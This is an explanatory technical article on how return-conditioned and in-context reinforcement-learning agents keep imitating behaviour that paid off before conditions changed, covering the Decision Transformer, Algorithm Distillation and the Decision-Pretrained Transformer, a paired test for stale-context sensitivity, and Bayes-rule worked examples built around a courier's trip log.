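# Imitation of obsolete behaviour by sequence-model agents, and data filtering against it

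## How agents learn to act by predicting recorded actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents choose actions and receive numerical rewards for the results. In classical methods, the agent estimates how much reward each action will bring and improves by trial and error. In a simpler alternative, prominent since 2021, researchers train a sequence model, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next action in records of past behaviour. The trained model then acts by carrying out its own predictions. Because such an agent depends heavily on its records, it may keep repeating actions that used to succeed after rewards change, the environment responds differently, or a command acquires a new meaning. This failure is the imitation of obsolete behaviour, and one family of proposed remedies filters the data from which the agent learns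 or acts.

A courier firm that logs its riders' trips illustrates the terms used here. At each junction, the log records what the rider saw, which turn the rider took and any payment for a parcel delivered there. The record of one whole trip is a trajectory, and the sum of its payments is its return. A policy is the rule a rider uses to choose turns. Formally, it assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A regime is a period in which the pay scheme, the streets and the meaning of the dispatcher's codes all stay the same. A shift ends the regime. For example, a bridge may close, the firm may start to pay for punctuality instead of parcels, or code B may change from meaning the river road to meaning the ring road. After the shift, the old log still accurately describes what riders did and earned, but a rider who follows it may earn much less.

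### Copying the recorded action

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from such a log. Training shows a network each recorded situation and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numerical parameters, until the recorded action receives a high probability. In symbols, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ),

where θ stands for the weights, π for the policy, sₜ and aₜ for the situation and action at step t, and the sum runs over all recorded steps. Suppose riders reached one junction a hundred times and turned left on seventy of those visits. If nothing else distinguishes the visits, the loss is lowest when the network gives "left" a probability of 0.7. Payments appear nowhere in the formula, so the network copies poor riders along with good ones, in proportion to their share of the log.

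An obvious fix is to copy only the recordings of good behaviour. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Decision Transformer* as percentile behaviour cloning, which ranks the recordings by return (total reward) and trains only on the top slice. With data from a half-trained agent's practice runs on a simulated hopping robot, cloning everything scored 27.6 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while cloning the best tenth scored 70.6. The ranking is a quality filter, a rule that keeps data according to how good the behaviour was when recorded. It can also discard too much. On the Atari game Breakout, where the researchers used only 1% of the available recordings, cloning the best tenth of that sample scored 28.5 and cloning all of it scored 138.9.

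### Asking for a return

The Decision Transformer, the main proposal of the same paper, keeps all the data and labels it with what happened next. It uses a transformer, a network that takes in a sequence of units called tokens and computes each prediction from a weighted combination of the current and earlier ones. For every recorded step, the designers first compute the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

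R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

A rider who earned 2, 0 and 5 euros at three successive stops has returns-to-go of 7, 5 and 5. The training sequence then interleaves three tokens per step, in the order return-to-go, state, action:

(R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …).

Each training sample is a stretch of K steps from the log, or 3K tokens, and the network learns to predict aₜ from everything up to and including sₜ. The target is still the recorded action, as in behaviour cloning, but the input also includes the return-to-go. For their Atari comparison, Chen and colleagues obtained the behaviour-cloning baseline by using the same network without the return-to-go.

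At run time no future rewards exist yet, so the user supplies a target in their place. The procedure is a loop:

1. Enter a high target return, say 7, and the starting state.
2. Let the model predict an action, and carry it out.
3. Subtract the reward received from the target. After a payment of 2, the next return-to-go token is 5.
4. Append the new target and the new state, drop anything older than the last K steps, and repeat.

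A return-conditioned model predicts the action that followed, given the history and the return later obtained. Such models are appealing because they can do better than the average of their training data. In the Decision Transformer paper's introductory example, an agent must find the shortest path through a network of nodes, losing one point for each step until it reaches the goal. The model is trained only on random walks. When conditioned on the highest returns, it still produces optimal paths, because some of the random steps led quickly to the goal and the return-to-go identifies them. A harder test used a door that gave a reward only if the agent had picked up a key two rooms earlier. Trained on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and behaviour cloning 1.6%.

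However, the agent learns which actions produce a high return only from the log. So after conditions change, a request for a high return can lead it to repeat actions that earned one only under the old conditions.

### Imitating a learner

A Decision Transformer does not improve with practice after training. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, attribute this to the training data. Records of finished experts contain no learning, and although records of agents in training do, earlier models took in too short a stretch of them for the improvement to show. Their remedy, Algorithm Distillation, trains a model on learning histories, which record a learning agent's successive attempts at a task, from first trials to competence.

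The method begins by running an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saving everything each run produces. A transformer then learns to predict every action from the history before it, and this history spans several episodes, that is, several complete attempts. The loss is

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ),

where n counts the tasks, oₜ is the current observation and hₜ₋₁ the whole preceding history of observations, actions and rewards. Formally this is behaviour cloning with a much longer input, and it includes no target return. The difference lies in what the recorded agent was doing. Since that agent kept getting better, the model can predict its next action accurately only by inferring how far it had come and how it would act after a little more improvement.

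A model's context is the past experience included in its input when it chooses an action. When a trained model starts an unfamiliar task, its context is empty. As it acts, its actions and rewards fill the context, and its behaviour improves while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context adaptation. In one test, Dark Room, an agent on a 9 × 9 grid knows its own coordinates but must find an invisible goal from the reward alone. Algorithm Distillation learned to find new goals. Laskin and colleagues trained a control model in the same way but only on expert trajectories, and it failed to explore and learn in most of the environments they tried. On a related key-and-door task, near-optimal learning required contexts of two to four episodes.

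Another experiment with Algorithm Distillation comes closer to a change of conditions. The agent repeatedly chose among ten slot-machine arms. The odd-numbered arms were more likely to pay out in 95% of cases during training, but the even-numbered arms were favoured at evaluation. Algorithm Distillation performed nearly as well under this reversal as the hand-designed algorithm it had imitated, which shows that evidence in the context can override a tendency in the training data. But the reversal happened between training and evaluation. The task never changed within an evaluation run, so all the experience in the context came from the same conditions the agent was acting in.

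### Predicting the best action

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained to predict optimal actions instead of imitating a learner. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) build each training example by drawing a task τ, collecting a set D of interactions with it, drawing a separate query state s from the task, and looking up the optimal action a* for s. The model learns to predict a* from D and s, with the loss −log M(a* | s, D; θ) summed over contexts of growing length. The interactions in D may be random, expert or anything between, because the model uses them as evidence about which task it faces and never has to reproduce them.

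The trained model can be used offline, where the user gives it an existing set of interactions and it acts on them immediately, or online, where it starts with an empty set and adds each episode it completes. In a version of Dark Room with goals absent from training, the model reached an average return of 61.5 when given contexts of random behaviour whose average return was 1.1. Algorithm Distillation did worse from such random contexts. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its learning to produce a policy better than the one in its context, which need not be the best one.

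They also prove that, if the model fits its training distribution exactly, a slightly modified version of the method behaves like posterior sampling. This is a procedure that keeps a probability for every task the agent might be facing, draws one task according to those probabilities, and acts optimally for it. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt through context in changing environments, write the underlying belief as

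b(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) · ∏ p(o′, r | o, a; ξ),

where ξ is the hidden task, p(ξ) its prior probability, and the product runs over every transition in the context, from an observation o and action a to a reward r and a new observation o′. Each transition contributes one factor, and its age plays no part. That is correct so long as a single task produced the whole context, which is how the training examples were made.

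The Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs optimal actions to train on, but Lee and colleagues found that actions from an agent trained separately on each task can replace them with only a slight loss in performance. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, still regard the data requirements of both methods as stringent, because Algorithm Distillation needs complete learning histories over a wide range of tasks and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs optimal policies.

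Later work builds on these systems of 2021 to 2023. Dong and colleagues keep the architecture of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer but replace its optimal labels with weighted suboptimal ones. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) filters the training data of Algorithm Distillation, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and a newer relative that adds planning. The Decision Transformer is now used mainly as a foundation for other designs, and Run and Ding count several larger or more specialised sequence models of 2025 as variants of it.

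### Weights and context

Past experience can affect an agent's behaviour in two ways. During training, it changes the weights. Each update, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), takes a small step of size α in the direction that lowers the loss, and once training stops, the final weights apply to every later decision. During use, experience is held in the context and affects only the decisions made while it remains there. Laskin and colleagues use the established terms in-weights and in-context learning. For the courier, the weights correspond to habits from years of riding, and the context to the last few pages of the open logbook.

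The designs differ in how much they rely on the model's weights and how much on its context. The Decision Transformer stores nearly everything in its weights and sees 30 or 50 recent steps in the Atari experiments. Even that short context matters, since its score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5 when it saw only one step. *Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* suggests that the earlier steps may help the model identify which of the many recorded policies it is continuing. In Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the weights hold a general way of using experience, and the context supplies the details of the task.

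An agent that receives a long input may not use it to adapt. Run and Ding suggest testing this directly by keeping the observation the same, swapping the context, and checking whether the action probabilities change and whether the change brings more reward. Outdated behaviour stored in the weights also needs a different repair from outdated behaviour drawn from the context. Deleting an outdated trajectory from the training set does not change a model that has already learned from it, and clearing the context does not change the weights.

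### What the training objectives reward

All four methods reduce to predicting an action, and they differ in which action and from what information.

| Method | Action to predict | Information given | What a low loss requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The recorded one | The current state, sometimes recent steps | Matching what the recorded agents did |
| Decision Transformer | The recorded one | Recent states, actions and returns-to-go | Matching what they did on the way to a given return |
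| Algorithm Distillation | The learner's next one | Earlier episodes of the same learning history | Matching how the learner changed with experience |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | The optimal one for the task | A query state and interactions from the same task | Giving the right answer for the task behind the context |

No entry in the last column depends on the conditions under which the agent will later act. A return-to-go adds up the rewards the environment gave at the time of recording. An optimal-action label is optimal for the task from which the designers drew it. If the firm in the example changes its pay scheme, the numbers in the old log stay the same, and so does the loss of a model that fits the log perfectly. Determining whether the recorded behaviour would still succeed therefore requires information from outside the loss, such as fresh rewards or the date of a known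 change.

The training data could in principle make up for part of this. Run and Ding argue that if learning histories include changes of task or reward, a model may learn from them how to respond to such changes. If every history is stationary, the model may instead learn to keep trusting behaviour that once earned high returns. They propose checking a dataset for examples in which previously useful context becomes invalid and the training signal favours a change of behaviour. The check has to cover individual stretches of input, because a dataset can span thousands of tasks while each stretch contains only one. Their argument, made in a survey, is based on how the objectives work, not on a controlled comparison of the two kinds of training data. The original recipes do use stationary data, since Algorithm Distillation takes each history from one learner on one task and the Decision-Pretrained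 Transformer fills each context from a single task.

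## What counts as imitating obsolete behaviour, and how to test for it

A courier who keeps riding towards a bridge that closed last week may be copying trips that used to pay well, may have missed the news, or may know about the closure but not which other road to try. An onlooker can't tell these cases apart. Run and Ding, whose July 2026 survey lists the ways adaptation through context goes wrong, use the term "stale imitation" only for the first case, where a model imitates trajectories that earned high returns before the rewards or dynamics changed. The usual symptom is strong performance before the shift, then slow recovery or none.

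An action counts as stale imitation only if it produced a high return in an earlier regime, a shift has made it a poor choice, and the agent repeats it because of the record of its earlier success. Trying the action in both regimes shows whether the first two conditions hold. The third is harder to establish, because an agent with no record of the old successes might pick the same action by chance.

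### When a piece of context is still valid

An old trajectory does harm only through its effect on present decisions, and Run and Ding define the validity of a context item by that effect:

νₜ(cᵢ) = E[Q(sₜ, aₜ | Cₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ | Cₜ without cᵢ)].

Here Cₜ is the whole context at step t and cᵢ is one item in it, such as a trajectory. Q is the expected future reward, under current conditions, from the action aₜ that the agent chooses in situation sₜ with the context it is given. E averages over situations and the agent's random choices. The value is positive if the item improves decisions and negative if the agent would do better without it.

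Suppose the river road earns the courier 9 euros a trip and the ring road 6. A logbook page about a good trip along the river raises the chance of choosing the river road from 0.2 to 0.7. Expected earnings are 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6 euros without the page and 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1 with it, so its validity is +1.5. The firm then changes its pay scheme so that the river road earns 3 euros and the ring road 8. If the page still influences the courier as strongly, expected earnings are 7.0 euros without it and 4.5 with it, so the same page now has a validity of −2.5.

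The formula does not include a trajectory's age. An old trip remains useful if the shift did not change what it records. For example, a new pay scheme does not change the streets, so the log still shows where each turn leads. An old trajectory can also become valid again when its regime returns. A recent trajectory can mislead if it was recorded just before an abrupt change of reward, and Run and Ding add that a recent trajectory may come from random exploration or a faulty policy. Resemblance to the present is no more reliable than age, because two situations can look identical but reward opposite actions.

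Because the measure removes one item at a time, its result depends on what else the context contains. If ten pages contain praise for the river road, removing any one may change nothing, so each page scores close to zero even though the ten together do serious harm. A test for stale imitation therefore has to add or remove the old trajectories as a group.

### Poor demonstrations and outdated ones

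An outdated demonstration can be distinguished from a poor one by comparing its return when it was recorded with the return the same behaviour would get today. An outdated demonstration had a high return when recorded but would have a low one now, whereas a poor demonstration had a low return from the start. The behaviour in a poor demonstration may have a higher return now, as with a rider who took the ring road when its return was still low. A quality filter uses only the return at recording, so it keeps the outdated trip and discards the ring-road trip that would now be worth copying.

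Evaluators can easily confuse imitating obsolete behaviour with imitating poor behaviour. Imitating a poor demonstration is also a failure, but it can happen even when conditions never change. Run and Ding warn that training on data of mixed quality can lead to mistaking low quality for a change of conditions, and observe that benchmarks seldom vary data quality separately from the task. Poor demonstrations don't always mislead an agent, either. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer did well even when its contexts consisted of random behaviour.

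### Neighbouring failures

Stale imitation is one of seven failures in Run and Ding's taxonomy. For each failure, they describe a mechanism and an experiment that would expose it.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale imitation | The agent copies high-return trajectories from before the shift | Add old optimal demonstrations to a context from after the shift |
| Context inertia | A long old context outweighs new evidence, and behaviour changes late | Lengthen the old part and hold the new evidence fixed |
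| Mode collapse | The agent treats several regimes as one familiar regime | Measure the return in each regime separately |
| Retrieval contamination | A memory search returns similar but invalid trajectories | Compare search by similarity with search among valid items only |
| Compression loss | A summary leaves out the evidence of the change | Keep the new events in full and compress only the old ones |
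| Action-token mismatch | The agent assumes that commands still have their old effects | Swap, disable or rescale actions at a known moment |
| Over-forgetting | The agent discards old context that becomes useful again | Bring an old regime back and time the recovery |

Context inertia is the failure most similar to stale imitation, and both can occur in the same run. Inertia depends on the amount of old context, which can outweigh a few new observations even if no single old trajectory was remarkable. Stale imitation depends on how successful the old behaviour was, so one excellent trajectory might be enough to cause it. Varying the length of the old context helps to tell them apart. If the first old trajectory causes most of the harm and the next fifty add little, stale imitation is the more likely explanation. If recovery takes longer each time more old history is added, that suggests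 inertia.

With an action-token mismatch, the agent has a sound plan but gives the wrong commands. If the dispatcher's code B used to mean the river road and now means the ring road, a rider who sensibly wants to avoid the ring road may still enter B and end up on it. Run and Ding suggest a control in which the agent receives a description of the new commands. A rider with a sound plan then recovers, whereas a stale imitator translates the codes correctly but still takes the outdated route. The distinction is less clear for an agent that replays a string of commands without a plan. It shows both action-token mismatch and stale imitation, because a change in the meaning of actions counts as a shift.

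Another agent may notice the change and abandon the old action but fail to find a better one. This failure is not among the seven, although Run and Ding list exploration under changing feedback as a separate open problem. The agent's return curve can look just like a stale imitator's, high before the shift and low afterwards, so the evaluator has to look at the actions themselves. If the rider has stopped taking the river road and still earns little, the rider is no longer copying the old log. If an agent also predicts the consequences of its actions, the evaluator can check those predictions too. An agent that keeps predicting the old consequences after seeing new ones has not adapted, while one that predicts the new consequences correctly but still acts badly has a planning problem.

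### Cases at the edge of the definition

If the firm raises all its rates by a tenth, the rewards change and a new regime begins, but the river road still pays best. A rider who keeps taking it is not showing stale imitation, even if the rider is only copying the log. This shift is useless as a test because a copying agent and an adapting agent make the same trip. The evaluator needs a shift that changes which action is best.

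An old regime can also return. If the original pay scheme comes back after a few months, the river road is right again, and an agent that deleted its old trajectories at the first change has to relearn that route, which is over-forgetting. But a good score in this last phase proves little by itself, because an agent that never adapted would also do well once its old habit became correct again. Run and Ding therefore want every claim about a memory mechanism tested with at least one case where the agent should discard old context and one where it should recover it. Otherwise, an agent could excel by reading only recent experience if the change is one-way, or by keeping everything if old conditions return.

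The definition also covers announced changes. An agent that receives the message "the firm now pays for punctuality" and goes on maximising parcels is still repeating obsolete behaviour, but here the change is in what counts as success. Run and Ding label each experiment by what changes, how the change unfolds over time and how visible it is. An announced switch of rewards is "reward/abrupt/explicit", and one that the agent must infer from several interactions is "reward/abrupt/partial". An agent that copes with the announced switch has mostly shown that it can follow an instruction, and it may have come to rely on announcements without using its own experience.

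Immediately after a hidden change in conditions, the context contains no sign of the change, so even an ideal agent may repeat the old action. It would be odd to call that a failure. A fair test must first give the agent evidence of the new conditions, then measure how the old trajectories affect its use of that evidence.

### The paired test

Run and Ding propose such a test. Dark Room, the grid task with the invisible goal, is a convenient example because moving the goal changes the rewards but not the observations.

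1. Place the goal in the north-east corner (regime 0) and collect trajectories that reach it quickly and earn high returns.
2. Move the goal to the south-west corner (regime 1).
3. Collect a little valid evidence from regime 1, for example two episodes that find the new goal.
4. Prepare two contexts for the same starting position. One contains the two new episodes, and the other contains the same two episodes plus the old trajectories.
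5. Run the agent with each context, repeat this from many starting positions, and compare the returns.

The agent has the same evidence about the new goal in both conditions, so if it does worse when the old trajectories are present, ignorance of that goal cannot explain the difference. The observations need to be similar in the two regimes because otherwise the agent might recognise the task from its surroundings. The old trajectories also need to have been excellent for the old goal. Run and Ding point out that weak ones are too easy to ignore and would make the agent look safer than it is.

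Adding old trajectories also makes the context longer, and the length alone may hurt the model's performance. Neutral padding of equal length controls for this. Another control fills the same space with valid trajectories from regime 1, which shows whether the agent can use a long context when all of it is current. The order and format must also match across conditions, because changing either could also affect the results.

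Another comparison uses the known time of the shift to remove all earlier context. In the simple version above, this leaves only the two new episodes. The comparison is more informative when the agent runs through both regimes and builds up its own history. If the agent does well with the shortened history but badly with the full one, it can act in the new regime, and its problem is detecting the change or managing the context. If it does badly with both, removing old context will not be enough.

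The agent's weights must stay frozen during the test, because an agent that updates them might recover by retraining, and the result would then reveal little about its use of context. Run and Ding also test the agent with no context, to show what it does from training alone.

### Stale-context sensitivity

The main result of the paired test is a subtraction:

S = J(valid) − J(valid plus stale),

where J is the expected return with the given context. Run and Ding call S the stale-context sensitivity. To see how the controls affect its reading, take the courier after the change of pay scheme, when the river road earns 3 euros and the ring road 8. The probabilities below are invented for the example.

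| Context | Chance of taking the ring road | Expected return J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| New trips only | 0.90 | 7.5 |
| New trips and neutral padding | 0.80 | 7.0 |
| New trips and further new trips of the same length | 0.96 | 7.8 |
| New trips and old trips | 0.30 | 4.5 |

The sensitivity is 7.5 − 4.5 = 3.0 euros per trip. Padding lowers earnings by 0.5, so the content of the old trips accounts for the other 2.5. Comparing the old trips with the further new ones gives a larger gap, 3.3, because it includes the benefit of extra good evidence as well as the harm from bad evidence. The rider with both kinds of trips also earns less than the rider with no log, so in this example the old trips more than cancel out the benefit of the new ones.

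A sensitivity of zero can have several causes. The agent may have recognised the old trips as obsolete, or it may ignore its context entirely and earn 5.5 under every condition. Training may also have fixed the old habit so firmly in its weights that it always takes the river road and earns 3. The test measures only the harm that comes through the context, so it can miss obsolete behaviour stored in the weights. This matters most for designs like the Decision Transformer, which store nearly everything there. The run without context is a partial safeguard, because an agent that already favours the old action with an empty context probably learned it in training.

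S can also be negative, when the old trips still contain something useful, such as the layout of the streets. Because S is measured in the units of the reward, sensitivities from different environments can't be compared until they are put on a common scale.

### Recovery time, and what an average hides

Sensitivity compares contexts at one stage of adaptation. Recovery time describes how long the poor performance lasts. For a shift at time τ, Run and Ding define it as

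T is the smallest k ≥ 0 for which the mean of J over the w steps starting at τ + k is at least α times the best policy's mean over the same steps.

It is the first moment after the shift from which the agent earns at least a fraction α of the best possible return, averaged over w steps so that one lucky result does not count as recovery. A step may be a single action or a whole episode, depending on the experiment.

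Average return can hide an agent's failure to adapt. For example, two agents might each run for 100 episodes, with a shift after episode 80 and a best possible return of 10 per episode throughout. Agent A earns 10 per episode before the shift and 1 per episode after it. Agent B earns 8.5 per episode before the shift, 3 in each of the next four episodes, and 8 per episode from then on. Both total 820 and average 8.2. With α = 0.8 and w = 3, agent B has a recovery time of 4, because the three-episode window that starts after those four episodes averages 8, while the window starting one episode earlier averages only 6.3. Agent A never recovers, and will keep earning 1 per episode if the new conditions last.

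Researchers who study changing environments often prefer dynamic regret, the total shortfall against a policy that is optimal in each regime. Run and Ding consider it more diagnostic than average return, but in this example it distinguishes the agents only if it is split at the shift. Over the whole run, both agents have a shortfall of 180. From the shift onwards, the shortfall is 180 for agent A and 60 for agent B.

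A slow recovery could come from old trajectories, poor exploration or a task that is hard to relearn. To find out whether the old trajectories contribute, the evaluator has to measure whether removing them shortens recovery time.

### Has anyone run the test?

Run and Ding propose the protocol and report no experiments of their own. As of October 2026, no known paper reports running the full protocol, with old high-return trajectories, matched controls, frozen weights and measured recovery, although such work may exist under another name. In their survey, Run and Ding credit one earlier submission on continual in-context reinforcement learning with a benchmark and measures of recovery after a shift, but they list a shared set of tests with stale-context comparisons as work still to be done.

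Several studies partly address this question. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained the language model Llama 3.1 by reinforcement learning on Frozen Lake, a grid game, and report that it adapts to changing environments. This is encouraging, but an agent can perform much worse because of its old experience while it adapts, and only a paired comparison would measure that loss. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi, in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that transformers can achieve nearly optimal dynamic regret in changing environments. This suggests that the architecture can cope with change, but does not show that a particular trained model does. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) concerns frozen language models whose context lists raw past trajectories with their rewards, so an evaluator could insert old successes directly. If imitation does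 dominate in such models, as the title suggests, they are obvious candidates for the paired test.

The most similar test design comes from work on the memory of language-model agents. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave models the current facts in every prompt, such as the right room for a meeting, and compared accuracy with and without an outdated note. This is the same subtraction as in S, but with accuracy instead of return and the sign reversed. The largest model they tested, with 8 billion parameters, ignored a plain outdated note and lost no accuracy. As the researchers made the note look more current, the model began to follow it. With the strongest version, the model followed the note every time and its accuracy fell to zero.

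The meeting-room experiment shows that an outdated item can override correct evidence in the same context. But the item is a remembered fact, with no record of actions or the returns they earned. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) likewise tests outdated facts about users. The meeting-room prompts are also fixed texts, so there is no sequence of attempts over which to measure recovery. Dating an old note later than the current evidence also gives the model a false clue. A model that trusts the newest date is following a sensible rule, so its error is different from copying a behaviour because that behaviour once earned a high return.

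## Why asking for a high return can bring back old behaviour

Ordinary use of a return-conditioned model can bring back obsolete behaviour stored in its weights when the user requests a return that only the old regime yielded. Bayes' rule explains why such a request has this effect, which the paired test may miss.

### A target return also selects a regime

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a return-conditioned model learns P(a | s, R). This is the share of action a among the records that passed through situation s and went on to earn R. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to rewrite it as

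P(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s),

where β(a | s) is how often the recorded agents chose a in situation s. The model starts from their usual behaviour and shifts probability towards the actions that R tended to follow.

This formula assumes that one environment produced the whole log. Suppose instead that the log pools several regimes and the model can't see which regime a record came from. The ordinary rules of probability then expand the same policy as

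P(a | s, R) = Σ_z P(z | s, R) · P(a | s, R, z), with

P(z | s, R) = P(z | s) · P(R | s, z) / P(R | s),

where z is the regime. The first line is a weighted average of what agents did in each regime on the way to R. The second line gives the weights. P(z | s) is the regime's share of the records in situation s, and P(R | s, z) is how often R followed in that regime. If the new regime never paid R, its weight is zero and it drops out of the sum, however recent its records are. Training contains no step that identifies regimes, and the selection happens only because the model matches the proportions in the log.

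### A log of 1,000 trips

In an example with invented numbers, a log contains 1,000 one-step trajectories. In each one, a rider chooses between routes A and B. The rider sees the same thing before every choice.

| Regime | Route | Trips | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | A | 720 | 10 |
| Old | B | 180 | 2 |
| New | A | 50 | 1 |
| New | B | 50 | 6 |

The new regime now applies, so B is the better route. The next table compares several ways of choosing a route from this log.

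| Rule | Chance of A | Average return now | Average return in the old regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 77% | 2.15 | 8.16 |
| Cloning the best tenth | 100% | 1 | 10 |
| Target return of 10 | 100% | 1 | 10 |
| Target return of 6 | 0% | 6 | 2 |
| Target return of 2 | 0% | 6 | 2 |
| Random choice | 50% | 3.5 | 6 |

All 720 records with a return of 10 come from the old regime and show route A. A user who asks for 10 therefore always gets A and a return of 1, less than choosing by coin toss would return on average. Plain behaviour cloning does better only because it also copies the riders who took B. Cloning the best tenth of trips fails in the same way as asking for 10, since the hundred best trips in the log are all old trips on A. Asking for 2, a poor return in this log, happens to produce the best route, because B used to return 2.

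Real networks distinguish less exactly between neighbouring returns, and some hardly respond to the target. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several variants of the Decision Transformer and found that on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, behaviour barely changed with the requested return. A model that ignores its target is effectively doing behaviour cloning, which would earn 2.15 instead of 1 in this example. Researchers want to remove this insensitivity, but here it happens to give some protection against old behaviour.

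The usual warning signs are also absent. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the target up to roughly the highest return in the dataset and falls steeply beyond it. A user who knows this will avoid asking for 15 but will see no reason to avoid 10, the most common return in the log. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes avoiding actions with little support in the data as the standard precaution when learning from a fixed dataset. That precaution does not rule out Route A, which has 770 records.

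### What the user has to know

The model avoids this problem if the situation s reveals the regime. Suppose every record carries a mark, "old" or "new", and the rider sees the current mark before choosing. When the mark is "new", the share P(z | s) is 1 for the new regime, and the 900 old trips no longer count. This requires someone to know what changed and when, to mark the log accordingly and to supply the right mark at run time. A rider may see a closed bridge from the junction but can't see a new pay scheme. The calendar date is a weaker substitute for the mark, because every date at run time is later than any date in the training data, so the network has to extrapolate.

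Even a correct mark doesn't make a target of 10 safe. No record combines the mark "new" with a return of 10, so the formula is undefined for that pair and the network's choice depends on how it generalises. The user still has to ask for a return that is achievable under the new regime.

Setting the target to 6 works without any mark, but the user must know that 6 is now the best available return. A few recent trips could show this, provided the user knows which trips came after the shift. The target must also be a return that was rare in the old regime. If B returned 10 in the new regime instead of 6, a request for 10 would match 720 old trips on A and 50 new trips on B. The model would choose A 94% of the time and get an average return of about 1.6, although 10 would be available on every trip. Both solutions also need some records from the new regime, and the log contains none if the shift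 comes after training.

The recent steps in a Decision Transformer's input can indicate the current regime, but the return target may still conflict with them. For example, a user might ask for a return of 20 when each trajectory has two trips under the same regime. If the model takes A and receives 1, a payment that occurs only in the new regime, the standard procedure subtracts that payment from the target and asks for 19 on the second trip. No single trip has ever paid that much, so the target matches nothing recorded in the new regime. A user who notices the low payment can lower the target to 6, but the subtraction rule does not make that correction.

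### Guarantees hold for the conditions in the log

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved when return conditioning delivers what the user asks for. Their theorem covers tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and it has three conditions:

- The requested return occurs in the data with probability at least α from every starting situation.
- The environment is nearly deterministic, meaning that each action has a usual reward and a usual next situation, and departs from them with probability at most ε.
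- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

Under these conditions, the average shortfall between the requested and the obtained return is at most ε(1/α + 2)H².

A hidden regime counts as randomness in this bound. In the pooled log, A usually yields 10 but yields 1 in 6.5% of trips, and B usually yields 2 but yields 6 in 21.7%, so ε is 0.217. Trips that return 10 make up 72% of the log, so α is 0.72. With H = 1 and the rewards rescaled, the theorem limits the shortfall for a target of 10 to about 7.4. The real shortfall in the new regime is 9. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the environment that produced the data, here a mixture of both regimes, and not the one the agent acts in after a shift. In the mixture, A averages 9.42, so the shortfall is only 0.58.

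Asking for the right return also has a drawback when the model has learned from limited data, because a second bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues grows in proportion to 1/α. A return of 6 makes up only 5% of the log, so for the same training error the bound is about 14 times looser for the useful target than for the obsolete one. Soon after a shift, the model has the least data for the returns worth requesting. Coverage can be a severe problem even without a shift. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the number of trajectories needed to learn a good policy grows exponentially with the length of the task. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps avoid this difficulty because they do not need whole successful trajectories.

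*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of successful trajectories never lowers the success rate. This imitation maximises the policy's estimated improvement within a limit on how far the policy can move from the recorded behaviour. To first order, the relative improvement in each situation equals the χ² divergence, a measure of how far the policy moves. Because the policy barely changes when the method fails, Russo proposes this divergence as a diagnostic, which a user can compute without running the new policy.

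The 1,000 trips show how this diagnostic can mislead after a shift. Russo's theory needs each trajectory to count as a success or a failure. His faithful conversion of returns labels a trip a success with probability equal to its rescaled return, so a trip worth 6 out of 10 succeeds 60% of the time. Imitating the successes then raises the share of A from 77% to 92%. For the pooled conditions, the diagnostic correctly gives a 12% improvement over behaviour cloning. In the new regime, the same change lowers earnings from 2.15 to 1.42, a loss of 34%. Russo assumes fixed transition probabilities and a fixed behaviour policy, but after a regime shift the recorded successes no longer match the present ones.

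### Luck and hidden regimes

Even in an environment that never changes, imitating high returns can go wrong through luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling task with three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average, but one of them pays exactly 1 about half the time. The training data come from a player who chooses actions at random. When the user asks for a return of 1, the model in effect imitates all the plays that earned 1, a third of which were lucky gambles. It therefore gambles a third of the time and loses 0.17 per play on average, although the safe action would have earned 1 every time.

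More data doesn't help, because the lucky gambles would still be a third of the matching records. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Paster and colleagues found that the return-conditioned agent did no better when they raised the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames. Changing the target helps only sometimes. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a safe action returns 0.99 and a gamble returns 1 once in a hundred tries. The agent always gambles if the target is 1, but takes the safe action if the target is 0.99. In another example, the good action has a 99% chance of returning 1 and the bad action has a 1% chance, but the recorded agents nearly always took the bad action. With a target of 1, the agent then chooses each action half the time, and no other target does better.

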